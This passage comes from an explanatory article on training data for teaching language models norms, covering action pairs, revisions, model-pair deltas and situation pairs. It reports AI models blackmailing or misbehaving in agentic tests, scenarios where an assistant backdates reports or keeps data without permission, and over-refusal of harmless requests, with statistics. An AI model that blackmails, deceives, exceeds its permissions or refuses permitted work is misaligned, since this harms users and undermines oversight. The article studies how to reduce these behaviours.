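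Baines and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiments. They ran the cheese experiment on six models with two values each, and in six of the twelve cases they found a clear effect of the documents that appeared only in combination with the demonstrations. In the blackmail-style tests, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 6% of runs after documents and good demonstrations. When 2% of the demonstrations showed bad behavior, the rate was 31% with the documents and 65% without them, so the documents gave some protection. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and AI companies may have better methods than the public ones Baines and colleagues followed.

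OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, gives another reason for caution. Its researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, including their reasons for not misbehaving, and then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. The documents improved the model's answers to questions close to their subject matter. But on most of the realistic chat tests, a model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did about equally well, and on tests of agents, neither model differed from one trained without such documents. Unlike Li and colleagues, the researchers didn't follow the documents with demonstrations of good behavior, which may be why the effect faded.

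### What a reason supplies and what a contrast supplies

Reasons and contrasts overlap. According to Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), people explain why one thing happened instead of another, even when they leave the other thing unsaid. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning. Similarly, the missing consent explains why the assistant kept the file instead of sending it, but not why it told Dana instead of silently ignoring her request.

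Explaining why one action is better than another compares the two in words, so a demonstration with a good explanation may already contain the unacceptable action. After training on advice, Claude's reasoning in the blackmail test went through five options, starting with blackmail, and gave a reason for rejecting it. SFT makes this kind of written reasoning more likely, but it changes the model's action only if the model acts on what it has written.

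A reason helps because it can name the feature that matters. In the earlier count, even a close action pair left 128 of the 255 possible rules, while the sentence "the file must stay because he hasn't consented" points to one feature of the action. It also names the fact in the record that the action depends on, which an action pair can't show. *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (2021) notes that it is easier to say what separates two outcomes than to list every cause of one, so explaining a given pair may be easier than explaining a single demonstration.

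A contrast works better when the developer recognizes a violation but can't say exactly what is wrong with it. It also doesn't rely on the model to connect words to actions. That connection was weak in the model that endorsed the charter and then chose the cheapest crew.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared the two approaches for teaching models to refuse harmful requests. They trained three models with plain SFT, SFT on responses that reason before deciding, and ORPO, a preference method that learns from action pairs without a reference policy. The table gives percentages, and lower is better in every column.

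| Model | Training | Disguised harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain SFT | 47.8 | 59.6 |
| | SFT with reasons | 45.3 | 42.8 |
| | Pairs | 21.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Plain SFT | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| | SFT with reasons | 38.6 | 0.8 |
| | Pairs | 3.4 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Plain SFT | 35.3 | 62.4 |
| | SFT with reasons | 36.6 | 24.0 |
| | Pairs | 18.8 | 32.0 |

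Pairs were much better at stopping disguised harmful requests. Reasons did more to prevent needless refusals in two of the three models, which fits the idea that reasons help a model tell similar situations apart. But differences in the training data complicate the comparison. The SFT models trained on 20,000 prompts and the ORPO models on a different set of 11,179, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the data as matched. They also detected needless refusals by searching for stock phrases, which could miss a refusal that consists of an explanation. They left combining pairs with reasons for future work.

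### Pairs with written explanations

That combination has had a test on general helpfulness. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had a language model write a reason $s$ for each preference and added a term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w)-u_\theta(x,y_l)\big)+\gamma\,\log\pi_\theta(s\mid x,\,y_w\succ y_l)\Big]$$

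The first term is the ordinary DPO loss. The second is an SFT loss on the reason, which the model learns to write after seeing the prompt, both responses and which one was preferred. $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term.

On one dataset, Mistral 7B trained with DPO on 9,000 pairs beat the model it started from in about 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. When also trained on reasons, it reached that win rate after 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. The reasons also seem to have clarified which feature mattered. Preferred responses in this dataset were shorter on average than rejected ones, but the model trained with DPO alone wrote answers more than five times as long as the model trained with reasons did. Just and colleagues observed that answers became much shorter when the reasons mentioned conciseness.

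The reasons have to be right. When the researchers shuffled them so that each pair came with a reason from another pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the original reasons. A model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10%.

The model learned faster from general reasons, such as that a response is clear and concise, than from detailed ones, but Kim and Kim found that specific reasons worked better for refusals. The tasks may explain the difference. Clarity improves answers to almost any question, but whether to refuse depends on the particular request. The consent norm likewise depends on the particular record, so for an action pair about Mr. Ruiz's file, a developer would do better to write "the first reply is better because consent is marked 'no' in his record" than "the first reply is more responsible."

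## Writing an acceptable and an unacceptable action for the same situation

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of 12,000 short stories, each with one action that follows a social norm, another that breaks it, and a consequence for each. In 2020, 130 crowdworkers, almost all of them in the United States, wrote about 14,000 stories, of which 12,000 passed a check by other workers. One story uses the norm that people should keep their pets on a leash. James wants to tire out his energetic border collie. In the acceptable action, he walks her on the leash for an hour, and she flops down exhausted at home. In the unacceptable one, he lets her off the leash to run around while he walks, and she jumps on a pedestrian.

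The writers followed rules that would suit any developer writing action pairs. Both actions had to be plausible and achieve what the person wanted. James tires out his dog either way, so a model can't tell the actions apart by whether he succeeds. Writers also had to avoid loaded words such as "assaulted" and "joyous," which would have revealed which action was acceptable. The two kinds of action ended up almost equally long, averaging 15.06 and 14.99 tokens.

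Emelin and colleagues then trained RoBERTa to label single actions as acceptable or unacceptable, and divided the stories into training and test sets in three ways. In the first, the test stories had the norms least like those in training. In the second, the test actions contained none of the 100 words most typical of one label. In the third, the test stories were those whose two actions had the most similar spelling, so they were the closest to minimal pairs in the collection. The table gives the percentage of actions labeled correctly.

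| What the classifier saw | Unfamiliar norms | No telltale words | Most similar actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 84 | 79 | 80 |
| Action and norm | 92 | 88 | 87 |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 93 | 92 | 90 |
| All of these and the consequence | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The classifier was 84% accurate without being given the norm. Some actions are wrong in nearly any situation, so this isn't all due to careless writing, but accuracy fell by five points without the words that hinted at the label. When the classifier was given the norm, the situation and the intention, its error rate was 10% on the most similar actions instead of 7%. Including the situation and intention also raised accuracy more on those actions, by three points instead of one. The label could be predicted almost perfectly from the consequence, because writers tended to reward good actions and punish bad ones. A developer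 should therefore leave consequences out of the pairs.

Nobody wrote these stories as minimal pairs. Emelin and colleagues later selected the stories whose two actions were similar for testing, and trained a classifier on those whose actions were less similar. The classifier did fairly well on the closely matched actions, but this doesn't show whether training on closely matched actions would have worked better.

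### The steps for one pair

For the consent norm, a developer could write an action pair as follows:

1. State the norm precisely enough that two people would label the same action the same way. "Respect customers' privacy" is too vague. "Give a customer's file, or anything in it, to someone outside the company only if the customer has consented" also covers sending a summary.
2. Fix the situation and include every fact on which the norm depends. Dana's request and the consent field in Mr. Ruiz's record must be identical for both actions.
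3. Write the acceptable action. It should do as much of what Dana wants as the norm allows, or the model may learn that being unhelpful is what makes a reply acceptable.
4. Copy the acceptable action and change only what violates the norm, along with any words that no longer make sense.
5. Compare the two replies for length, tone and format. Then repeat the comparison across the whole set of pairs, because a difference that looks harmless in one pair becomes a spurious feature if it recurs in most of them.

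The next table shows a first draft that skips the last two steps and a repaired version. In both, Dana has asked the assistant to forward the file to the broker at Halden, and the record is marked "Consent to share: no."

| Version | Acceptable action | Unacceptable action |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | The assistant keeps the file and replies, "Hi Dana, I'm so sorry, but Mr. Ruiz has not consented to our sharing his file, so I've had to hold on to it. I'd be very happy to ask him for you." | The assistant sends the file and replies, "Done." |
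| Repaired | The assistant keeps the file and replies, "Mr. Ruiz has not consented, so I haven't sent the file to the broker at Halden. I can ask him today." | The assistant sends the file and replies, "Mr. Ruiz has not consented, but I've sent the file to the broker at Halden. I can tell him today." |

In the first draft, the acceptable reply is much longer and includes a greeting, an apology, a reason and an offer of help, all of which the unacceptable reply lacks. A model could learn any of these differences instead of the norm. The repaired replies have 21 and 20 words, and both name the customer, mention the missing consent and offer to do something next. The remaining differences all follow from whether the assistant sent the file.

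The repaired pair also has a weakness, because an assistant that breaks the rule may not admit it so openly. The developer could add a second pair in which neither reply mentions consent, such as "I've sent the file to the broker at Halden" and "I haven't sent the file to the broker at Halden." This violation is more natural, and the two replies are still similar. If the company also requires the assistant to give the reason, that requirement needs its own pair, which can reuse the same acceptable action.

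### Revising one response to get the other

Writing thousands of pairs by hand is slow, so developers usually have a model produce at least one of the responses. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called CLAIR, in which a stronger model improves a response from the model being trained while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original becomes the rejected one.

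They applied it to Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4 Turbo as the reviser and 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and rated responses. They told GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher, to make the student's answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needed no correction. It had to reason about the changes before making them. They threw out revisions that changed the length too much.

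They compared these pairs with three other kinds built from the same prompts. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better of two responses sampled from Llama. The second used other models' responses from UltraFeedback, which already included judgments of them. In the third, GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own answer, which was always preferred to Llama's. The table shows the change in Llama's score, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored about 41% before this training. APO-zero is a loss that raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, whereas DPO only widens the gap between them.

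| Source of the pairs | DPO, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, June version | APO-zero, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over the original | 0.55 | 5.05 | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| Better of two Llama responses | 4.00 | 5.20 | 4.65 | 5.35 |
| Better of two responses from other models | 1.10 | 4.30 | 0.80 | 4.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over Llama's | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

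The first and last rows make the most useful comparison. In both, Llama wrote the rejected response and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred one. The main difference is that GPT-4 Turbo stayed close to Llama's response in the first row, which raised scores by 5 to 11 points, depending on the loss and the version of the test. When a preferred response differs from the rejected one in many ways at once, much of the training signal from DPO and similar losses apparently goes to differences that don't matter.

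The case for revising instead of judging is weaker. With APO-zero, revisions did clearly better on the June version, but with DPO they did worse on the June version and about as well on the August one. Each figure is also the best score among 18 saved versions of the model, which favors methods whose results vary a lot during training. These results give a developer who plans to use plain DPO no strong reason to prefer revisions.

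The revisions were also less minimal than instructed. On average, the two responses in a revised pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens, only slightly more than the 39% for two responses sampled from Llama. In one of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 Turbo corrects the number of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three but also adds a remark about Paris's fame as a culinary capital. Asking for clarity, correctness and engagement at once encourages such additions. For the consent norm, the instruction should be only to make the reply follow the norm and leave everything else unchanged.

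Anthropic had already used revision to teach norms in 2022. In the first stage of its method, Constitutional AI, a model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer using a written principle, and rewrites the answer. Anthropic then used SFT on the rewritten answers, so they served as demonstrations. Its preference pairs came from a later stage, in which a model chose between two sampled answers. A developer could instead pair each first answer with its revision. But as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out, these revisions were meant to make answers safer, not to create a minimal contrast, so the instructions would need to ask for minimal changes, as in CLAIR.

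Repairing a violation has the advantage that the unacceptable action is a mistake the model really makes. This works well for an assistant that sends the file in 70% of its responses, but not for one that sends it once in a thousand. In the second case, the developer can instead take an acceptable action and have a model rewrite it into a violation.

Someone then has to check that the result is a violation. Emelin and colleagues had BART, a language model from 2019, write actions that follow or break a norm, and asked people to rate them. Only 62% of its intended violations broke the norm, compared with 94% of those written by people. When asked to break a norm about kindness to the less fortunate, it wrote about a woman taking her leftovers to a food bank. Generating ten candidates and using a classifier to choose among them raised the share of real violations to 80%. Current models write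 much better, but a mislabeled pair still trains the model in the wrong direction, so the check is worth keeping.

### Taking responses from two models of different strength

A developer can cut costs further by doing without a judge or a reviser. A larger and a smaller model each answer every prompt, and the larger model's answer is always treated as preferred. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can work even when both models are weaker than the one being trained, because preference training depends more on the difference between two responses than on how good either one is.

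A trivial feature, the number of bold section headings in an answer, illustrates the idea. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 headings on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. DPO instead learned the direction of the difference between two answers and went far beyond both. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, the model averaged 81.1 headings and turned nearly every word into one. When both answers had three headings, the average barely changed, at 6.1.

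This helps a developer whose examples are imperfect, but it also creates a risk in the last step of the procedure. If acceptable replies consistently contain one more apology than unacceptable ones, the model may learn to add more than one.

In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3 and the prompts from its original preference data. The Tülu developers had collected responses from many strong models and had GPT-4o rate them, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used Qwen 2.5 3B to generate every preferred response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to generate every rejected one. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while training on the original preference data raised it to 63.0. GPT-4o's judgments favored the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs.

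They also prove that the approach can work for logistic regression, a simple classifier defined by a list of weights $\theta$. A student learns to prefer the labels of a teacher with weights $\theta_c$ to those of a less accurate teacher with weights $\theta_r$. On average, each update moves the student's weights along

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

This difference points partly toward the correct weights because the first teacher is closer to them, even if the student is more accurate than both teachers. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but with thousands of features, random errors seldom point in the same direction as the student's, so they do little harm. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least nine in ten pairs of teachers improve the student once there are more than 2,000 features.

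That last figure is based on the assumption that the teachers' errors point in random directions. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues object in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) that two fixed language models differ in regular habits as well as quality. If the larger model tends to use bulleted lists and the smaller one doesn't, lists predict the preferred answer throughout the data.

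They measure how serious this is by asking how often someone could guess the preferred answer from one style feature alone. Suppose the feature is an apology. The guesser picks the answer that contains an apology, and flips a coin if both or neither do. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the preferred answer has the apology, and $b$ the share in which only the rejected answer has it. The guesser is right in all of the first group, wrong in all of the second, and right half the time in the rest:

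$$\text{Accuracy}=a+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a-b)=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$$

Now let $p_c$ be the share of all preferred answers that contain an apology, and $p_r$ the same share for rejected answers. Pairs in which both answers apologize count equally toward both shares, so $a-b=p_c-p_r$. If the feature is more common in rejected answers, the guesser picks the answer without it, which is why the general formula has an absolute value:

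$$\text{Accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert$$

If the larger model apologizes in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the guesser is right 70% of the time. For example, if the two models write independently, about 49 of 100 pairs have an apology only in the preferred answer, 9 only in the rejected one, and 42 in both or neither. The guesser is right on the 49 and on about half of the 42, for a total of 70. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this rate.

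The overall figure can also hide a problem. Suppose the larger model apologizes 60 percentage points more often than the smaller one in requests about refunds, and 60 points less often in an equal number of requests about files. The two gaps cancel, so apologies predict nothing across the whole dataset. But within each kind of request the guesser is right 80% of the time, and a language model can easily tell the two kinds apart.

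Curci and colleagues suggest drawing answers from many models. If each model sometimes supplies the preferred answer and sometimes the rejected one, its typical patterns appear in both sets of answers, and $p_c$ and $p_r$ move closer together. They still differ if, for instance, better models generally write longer answers.

To test this, Curci and colleagues took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, which was built with many models and a judge, and replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models. They tried five pairs from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. The SFT version of OLMo 2 1B gained an average of 4.80 points across four benchmarks after DPO on the original data, but lost 0.14 points after DPO on single-pair data, averaged over the five pairs. Six other models also gained more from the original data than from answers by Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B.

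Some of the habits were easy to find. Qwen3 4B gave a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of their pairs. Answers from the paired OLMo models were almost the same length, but for one pair of models, a simple classifier that used only 11 formatting features of answers to math problems ranked a random preferred answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair, chosen as an extreme case, it did so almost always.

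The comparison between 4.80 and −0.14 doesn't isolate the effect of the number of models, because the original data also had a judge. Another experiment used nine models, ranked by their benchmark scores, and no judge. The table gives the average change on seven benchmarks.

| Model in training | Single pairs, no judge | Nine models, no judge | Many models and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.55 | 1.45 | 3.18 |
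| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 2.00 | 3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 0.15 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

Using more models helped in three of the four cases but closed less than half of the gap. The judge probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. The nine models may also have differed more in quality than the models in the single pairs, which could explain part of the improvement.

These results do not directly overturn those of Geng and colleagues, because Curci and colleagues didn't test Tülu 3 or the Qwen 2.5 pair that worked best for it, and many of the models they trained were much smaller. Geng and colleagues also matched the original preference data when they trained OLMo 2 7B. The approach seems to work with some combinations of models and fail with others, and nobody can yet predict which combinations will work.

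Model size is a poor guide to whether an answer follows a specific norm. A larger model writes better answers on average, but both models may send Mr. Ruiz's file, or the smaller one may withhold it only because it misunderstood the request. The developer would have to check each pair against the norm, which would eliminate the main saving.

Curci and colleagues derive the formula for models that write independently, but the derivation above doesn't need that assumption, so the formula also holds when one reply is an edited copy of the other. Suppose a developer has 1,000 action pairs about consent, with apologies in 620 of the acceptable replies and 180 of the unacceptable ones. Apologies alone then identify the acceptable reply 72% of the time. Removing 440 apologies from the acceptable replies, or adding 440 to the unacceptable ones, lowers this to 50%. The developer should repeat the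 count for each type of request and for other features such as greetings, lists and above-average length. Training a small classifier on all of these features can also reveal combinations that the separate counts miss.

### How far apart the two responses should be

Research on preference data mostly measures how much two responses differ in quality, rather than in wording. The two replies in the repaired consent pair are worded similarly but differ greatly in quality, because one follows the norm and the other breaks it.

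Geng and colleagues studied the quality gap with all 21 possible pairs of models from the Qwen 2.5 family, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the models' answers from 1 to 5. The trained model generally improved as the gap between the average ratings grew to about 0.55, but wider gaps brought no further benefit. The model got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of either the 32-billion or the 14-billion model. The rejected answers in those two datasets were probably better than what the model in training could write, so DPO taught it to avoid good behavior.

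*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports that the choice of rejected response matters little once it is clearly worse than the preferred one. The researchers used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model and corrects for length. Training with the best response preferred and the worst rejected gave a win rate of 36.5%. Rejecting the second-best response instead lowered it only to 33.6%, while preferring the second-worst response and still rejecting the worst lowered it to 25.8%.

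A stricter test kept the preferred responses the same and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the reward gap between preferred and rejected responses from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. Using better preferred responses while keeping the gap at about 3.5 raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%.

Geng and colleagues found, in contrast, that improving the preferred responses stops helping much once they are as good as what the model being trained already writes. The choice of test may explain the disagreement, since they averaged 11 benchmarks, most of which have checkable answers. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, using the best response as the preferred one, instead of the second-worst, raised accuracy on school math problems only from 79.3% to 80.4%, a far smaller effect than on AlpacaEval. Both studies suggest that the rejected response should be clearly worse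 than the preferred one, but that making it even worse gains little.

The choice of training loss matters when the two responses are very close in quality. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, split UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the difference in the responses' ratings and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Results got worse as the difference shrank. Pairs with small differences can also cause DPO to lower the probability of both responses, a problem that other losses may not have.

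Pang and colleagues then tried DPO on the clearer pairs first, followed by SFT on the preferred responses from the 7,387 least clear ones. This raised Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 14.4%, from 9.4% with ordinary DPO. After the same first stage, finishing with SFT worked better than dropping the unclear pairs or continuing with DPO. But the win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The AlpacaEval gain also depended on using little SFT, since the win rate dropped to 3.8% when Pang and colleagues applied SFT to about half of the pairs.

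The two responses in a pair can be closely worded, as long as one is acceptable and the other isn't. A small difference in ratings is a separate matter, and usually means that both responses are good or both are bad. If two replies both withhold Mr. Ruiz's file and one is slightly more polite, they don't form an action pair for the consent norm, but the developer can use them as demonstrations or as a tied pair. If one reply sends the whole file and the other sends a summary, both break the norm, and preferring the summary would teach the model that a smaller violation is acceptable. That pair needs a new acceptable action, regardless of how similar the two replies look.

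## Pairing situations that differ in one fact

An action pair holds the situation fixed, so it can't show which fact makes an action wrong. Four facts about Dana's request might be the reason to withhold the file: the record says "Consent to share: no," Dana works in sales, the recipient is a broker, and the file belongs to Mr. Ruiz. Suppose a learner considers every rule of the form "withhold the file if and only if all the facts in some set are true." There are 2⁴ = 16 such rules, including "always withhold," which comes from the empty set. All 16 require withholding the file here, so telling the learner that sending it would be unacceptable excludes none of them, no matter how many action pairs about this request it sees.

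If only the record changes, to "yes", sending the file becomes right. The eight rules that don't mention consent would still withhold the file, so the learner can discard them. If the second request also named an accountant instead of a broker, the learner could discard only four rules, and "withhold the file if the recipient is a broker" would remain. As with the edited film reviews, anything that is the same in both situations can't explain why the right answer changed.

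### How SIGMA builds its pairs

Zhang and colleagues automated the writing of situation pairs. In their method, SIGMA, a single model, Qwen 3.6 27B, writes the tasks, checks them, judges the answers and then trains on the results. It starts from a document that describes how it should behave, a list of 12 domains such as medicine and engineering, and three sources of trouble: a malicious user, misleading text in the environment, and the model's own bad motives. It then works as follows:

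1. For each source of trouble, the model lists behavioral contrasts. Each one sets an honest act against its dishonest alternative in at most a dozen words and mentions no setting. An example might be "admits the missed deadline vs. backdates the report."
2. The model places each contrast in one of the domains and writes a seed scenario of one or two sentences in which both acts are plausible. It then reviews the scenarios and drops unsuitable or repetitive ones, which left 935.
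3. The model makes eight attempts to turn each seed into a pair of tasks that differ in one decisive fact. For each task it also writes pass-or-fail criteria, a successful response and two failures.
4. Three verifiers check the pair, and the model revises it until it passes or the attempt runs out of budget.

One verifier checks that the successful response meets all the criteria and that the failures miss the ones they should. Another checks the criteria and the successful response against the document. The last has the model write new answers to the prompts and rejects the pair if the model already does everything right. The 7,480 attempts produced 7,137 pairs, or 14,274 prompts.

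In one pair, an assistant manages data for an ecology project, and its system runs faster if it keeps old datasets. A researcher requests an analysis that uses an old dataset, and the project lead approves. In one version, the lead adds that the assistant may keep the data for future queries. In the other, the lead approves a single analysis and no further retention. The assistant should do the analysis both times but keep the data only in the first version. One of the failures for that version is to discard the data out of caution. An assistant that is always cautious, or that always takes what it can get, therefore fails one of the two versions.

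Zhang and colleagues discarded the responses they had used only for checking. For SFT, they had the model write 16 new responses to each prompt while it could see the document. They kept the best response that fully complied with the document and trained the model to give it without seeing the document. If none of the 16 complied, they dropped the prompt, which could leave the other prompt in a pair unmatched. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model scored its own responses.

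The next table compares these models with one trained by SFT on 14,976 unpaired prompts. The same model wrote those prompts for the same domains and sources of trouble, and answered them with the document in view. The first column of results covers tests like Anthropic's blackmail scenario. The other two come from AgentHarm, which gives an agent harmful tasks and harmless ones that need the same tools, and scores how fully the agent carries them out.

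| Training | Misbehavior in blackmail-style tests (%) | Score on harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 22.6 | 76.6 |
| SFT, unpaired prompts | 11.6 | 15.5 | 71.8 |
| SFT, SIGMA pairs | 3.8 | 14.8 | 76.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, SIGMA pairs | 9.0 | 14.9 | 76.9 |

The SIGMA models did not become noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the refusal rate went from 1.2% to 0.8% with SFT and to 1.6% with reinforcement learning.

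Unpaired prompts produced about nine tenths of the improvement on the blackmail-style tests, so most of that gain doesn't depend on pairs. The unpaired prompts also lacked the seed scenarios, the criteria and the rounds of revision, and any of these could explain the remaining gap. The higher score on harmless tasks is consistent with pairs teaching the model when to help, but the margins of error are nearly five points on each side.

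The main data experiments measure the effects of verification and scale. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the first drafts of the pairs, misbehavior after reinforcement learning was 20.3%, compared with 9.0% for the verified versions. With one attempt per seed instead of eight, which produced at most 935 pairs, SFT still lowered misbehavior to 9.8%, and two attempts per seed lowered it to 1.1%. All of these models were trained on pairs, and the appendices don't test pairing either. A simple test would train one model on one randomly chosen task from every pair and another on both tasks from half of the pairs. Both models would train on the same number of tasks, written and checked in the same way.

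Pairs also depend on good responses in the cases where the assistant should help. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues generated the responses with a version of the document that covered safety but not helpfulness. Misbehavior fell further, but the score on harmless AgentHarm tasks dropped from 76.6 to 66.8. For the consent norm, a developer should check the responses to records marked "yes" as carefully as the others, since an assistant that sends the file but adds a lecture on privacy has also missed part of the norm.

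### Refusals triggered by the wrong cue

Over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests, is a clear case of a norm learned from the wrong cue. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace it to harmless wording in harmful training requests. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers, also contains ordinary phrases such as "can you help me" and "create a video." If every training request with these phrases leads to a refusal, the model may learn to refuse requests that contain them.

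GPT-4o rewrote each harmful training request to remove the harm while changing as little else as possible. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which rarely refuses, refused 4% of these harmless counterparts before SFT on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers, and 71% afterward. The rate was 45% when GPT-4o reworded the counterparts so loosely that several details disappeared. The model was therefore most likely to refuse harmless requests that closely resembled the harmful ones.

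Xue and colleagues then added 248 of these counterparts, with helpful answers, to the refusals used for training. They compared this with adding about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The table gives percentages for the Llama model.

| Test | Before training | With general instructions | With counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests refused (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
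| School math problems refused (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless but alarming requests refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The general instructions probably should have done better. The model refused 96% of school math problems after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions, which suggests a badly balanced mixture, and other researchers have trained on similar mixtures without such damage. Training with the counterparts also made the model answer harmful requests more often. This increase was larger with reinforcement learning than with SFT. After reinforcement learning with counterparts, the model answered 25% of the harmful SorryBench requests, compared with 8% with general instructions.

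Xue and colleagues provide better evidence that the match should be close in a further comparison, where they replaced the counterparts with looser versions. When GPT-4o could drop one detail from each counterpart, the model refused 54.6% of Koala requests, compared with 21.1% for close counterparts. When GPT-4o could drop any number of details, the rate was 60.3%. The loose counterparts were about as ineffective as the general instructions. They also led the model to answer fewer harmful requests, about 4% instead of 8%, so close counterparts made it more willing to answer both harmless and harmful requests. All these rates come from a search for stock refusal phrases, which can miss refusals worded unusually.

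The benefit can be very local, as López-Ávila and colleagues found with political requests. Training Qwen3 8B on refusals alone raised the share of XSTest questions it refused from 2% to 74%. Adding 5,000 general harmless examples reduced over-refusal, but the model still refused many harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. The researchers also added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of the harmful training requests and tested two models on 1,539 new pairs. The next table shows the results.

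| Model | Harmless training data | Harmful halves refused (%) | Harmless halves refused (%) | XSTest questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | General | 90.6 | 53.0 | 13.2 |
| | General and counterparts | 87.8 | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | General | 85.3 | 82.0 | 18.0 |
| | General and counterparts | 81.0 | 28.7 | 19.2 |

The counterparts nearly eliminated one kind of needless refusal in Qwen3 but did not reduce refusals of the XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. López-Ávila and colleagues built a separate set of 11,955 examples to reduce those, using phrases such as "liquidate assets" in a business context. Likewise, a developer who pairs situations about customer files should not expect the assistant to become more discerning about other subjects, such as refunds.

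Their results also make it less likely that the counterparts helped only by enlarging the training set. When they instead added 4,954 general harmless examples with answers from the model itself, the model still refused 31% of the harmless halves at the end of training. In the runs with counterparts, the rate stayed between 3% and 8%.

### Separating similar requests before teaching refusals

Refusals spread because similar requests affect the model's parameters in similar ways. Suppose one SFT step trains the model to give the refusal $y$ to a harmful request $x$. To a first approximation, the effect on another request $x'$ is

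$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x')\approx\eta\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of refusing that request. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is large and positive, so learning to refuse one request makes the model more likely to refuse the other.

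In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked a related measure of similarity during ordinary safety training. It was high between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar, such as asking how to kill a Python process, and it stayed high throughout. A harmless counterpart with a helpful answer counteracts the spread of refusals after it has begun, whereas Lu and colleagues tried to reduce the similarity before teaching any refusals.

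One method first trains the lower half of the network to represent 250 harmless requests that sound harmful differently from 500 harmful ones. Its contrastive loss pulls together the representations of requests from the same group and pushes apart those from different groups, with the strongest push for pairs that are hardest to tell apart. The second stage is ordinary SFT on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 refusals.

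For comparison, they trained other models without the contrastive stage and added the 250 harmless requests to the SFT data as plain demonstrations. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of harmless OR-Bench requests the model answered, and the second is the percentage of its responses to harmful requests that were safe.

| Model | SFT only | SFT with harmless demonstrations | Contrastive stage, then SFT |
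|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72, 72 | 69, 77 | 83, 81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34, 95 | 53, 95 | 71, 94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59, 93 | 59, 91 | 85, 91 |

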